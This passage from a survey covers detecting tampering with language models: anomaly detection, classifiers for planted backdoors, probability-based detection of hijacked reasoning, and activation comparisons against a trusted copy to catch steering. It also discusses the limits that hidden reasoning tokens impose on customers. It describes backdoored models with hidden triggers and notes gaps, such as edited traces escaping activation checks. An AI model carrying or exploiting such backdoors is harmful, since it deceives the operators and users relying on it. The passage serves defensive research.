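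*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) used this method among others. It distinguishes anomaly detection from the search for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Anomaly detection doesn't assume how the unusual behaviour arises, so it could in principle catch new kinds of tampering. It is also harder, and results don't always carry over. One detector that had done well in earlier work was much less accurate on the paper's models.

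*Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) took the easier approach of training a classifier on examples of the attack. It planted backdoors in four models and trained the classifier on 800 runs with a backdoor and 800 without. On 400 further runs, the classifier did better than a method that looks for suspicious words in the prompt. That method found 56 to 87 percent of the triggers, depending on its threshold. The comparison favors the classifier because an operator rarely has 800 examples of the tampering they are worried about.

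The probabilities a model assigns to the words in its reasoning can also reveal tampering. *STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses them to detect harmful reasoning triggered by a malicious input. The model assigns such reasoning a very high probability given that input but a very low one otherwise, and this difference identified it almost perfectly in models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies a related idea to models that reason about images. It measures how much the model revises its answer in the parts of the trace that depend on the image, and relates this to the model's uncertainty in those parts. The method worked well against four backdoors, mainly on multiple-choice questions.

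These methods target malicious inputs and planted backdoors, and neither study tested steering. An operator who stores the activations from each run could check for steering more simply, by running the same text through a trusted copy of the model and comparing the two sets of activations. Without steering they should match, so a steering vector would appear as a difference much larger than rounding error. This could show that the activations had changed, which length can't, but it requires storing a great deal of data. It also wouldn't reveal an edited trace, because both sets would come from the edited text. Detecting an edit would require a record of the words the model actually produced.

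### When the token count is all there is

Customers of commercial services can do very little of this. According to the PALACE study, in 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic typically withheld the full reasoning and provided at most a summary, but charged for every token. In one call to OpenAI's o4-mini, 2,624 of the 2,950 billed tokens were hidden reasoning. Two research groups also excluded closed models from their work. Hao and colleagues did so because they couldn't see the reasoning traces, and Napa and colleagues because the services don't let users supply the beginning of a trace.

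For detecting anomalies and tampering, length has an advantage over other measures because the provider reports the token count even when it hides the reasoning text. A customer could run a fixed list of prompts every week and notice if the average count rose by a third. They couldn't tell whether the cause was an update, a new setting, tampering or inaccurate billing, and rerunning the prompts wouldn't help without a trusted copy of the model to compare against. The provider could find the cause because it has the weights, the full traces and a record of what it changed.
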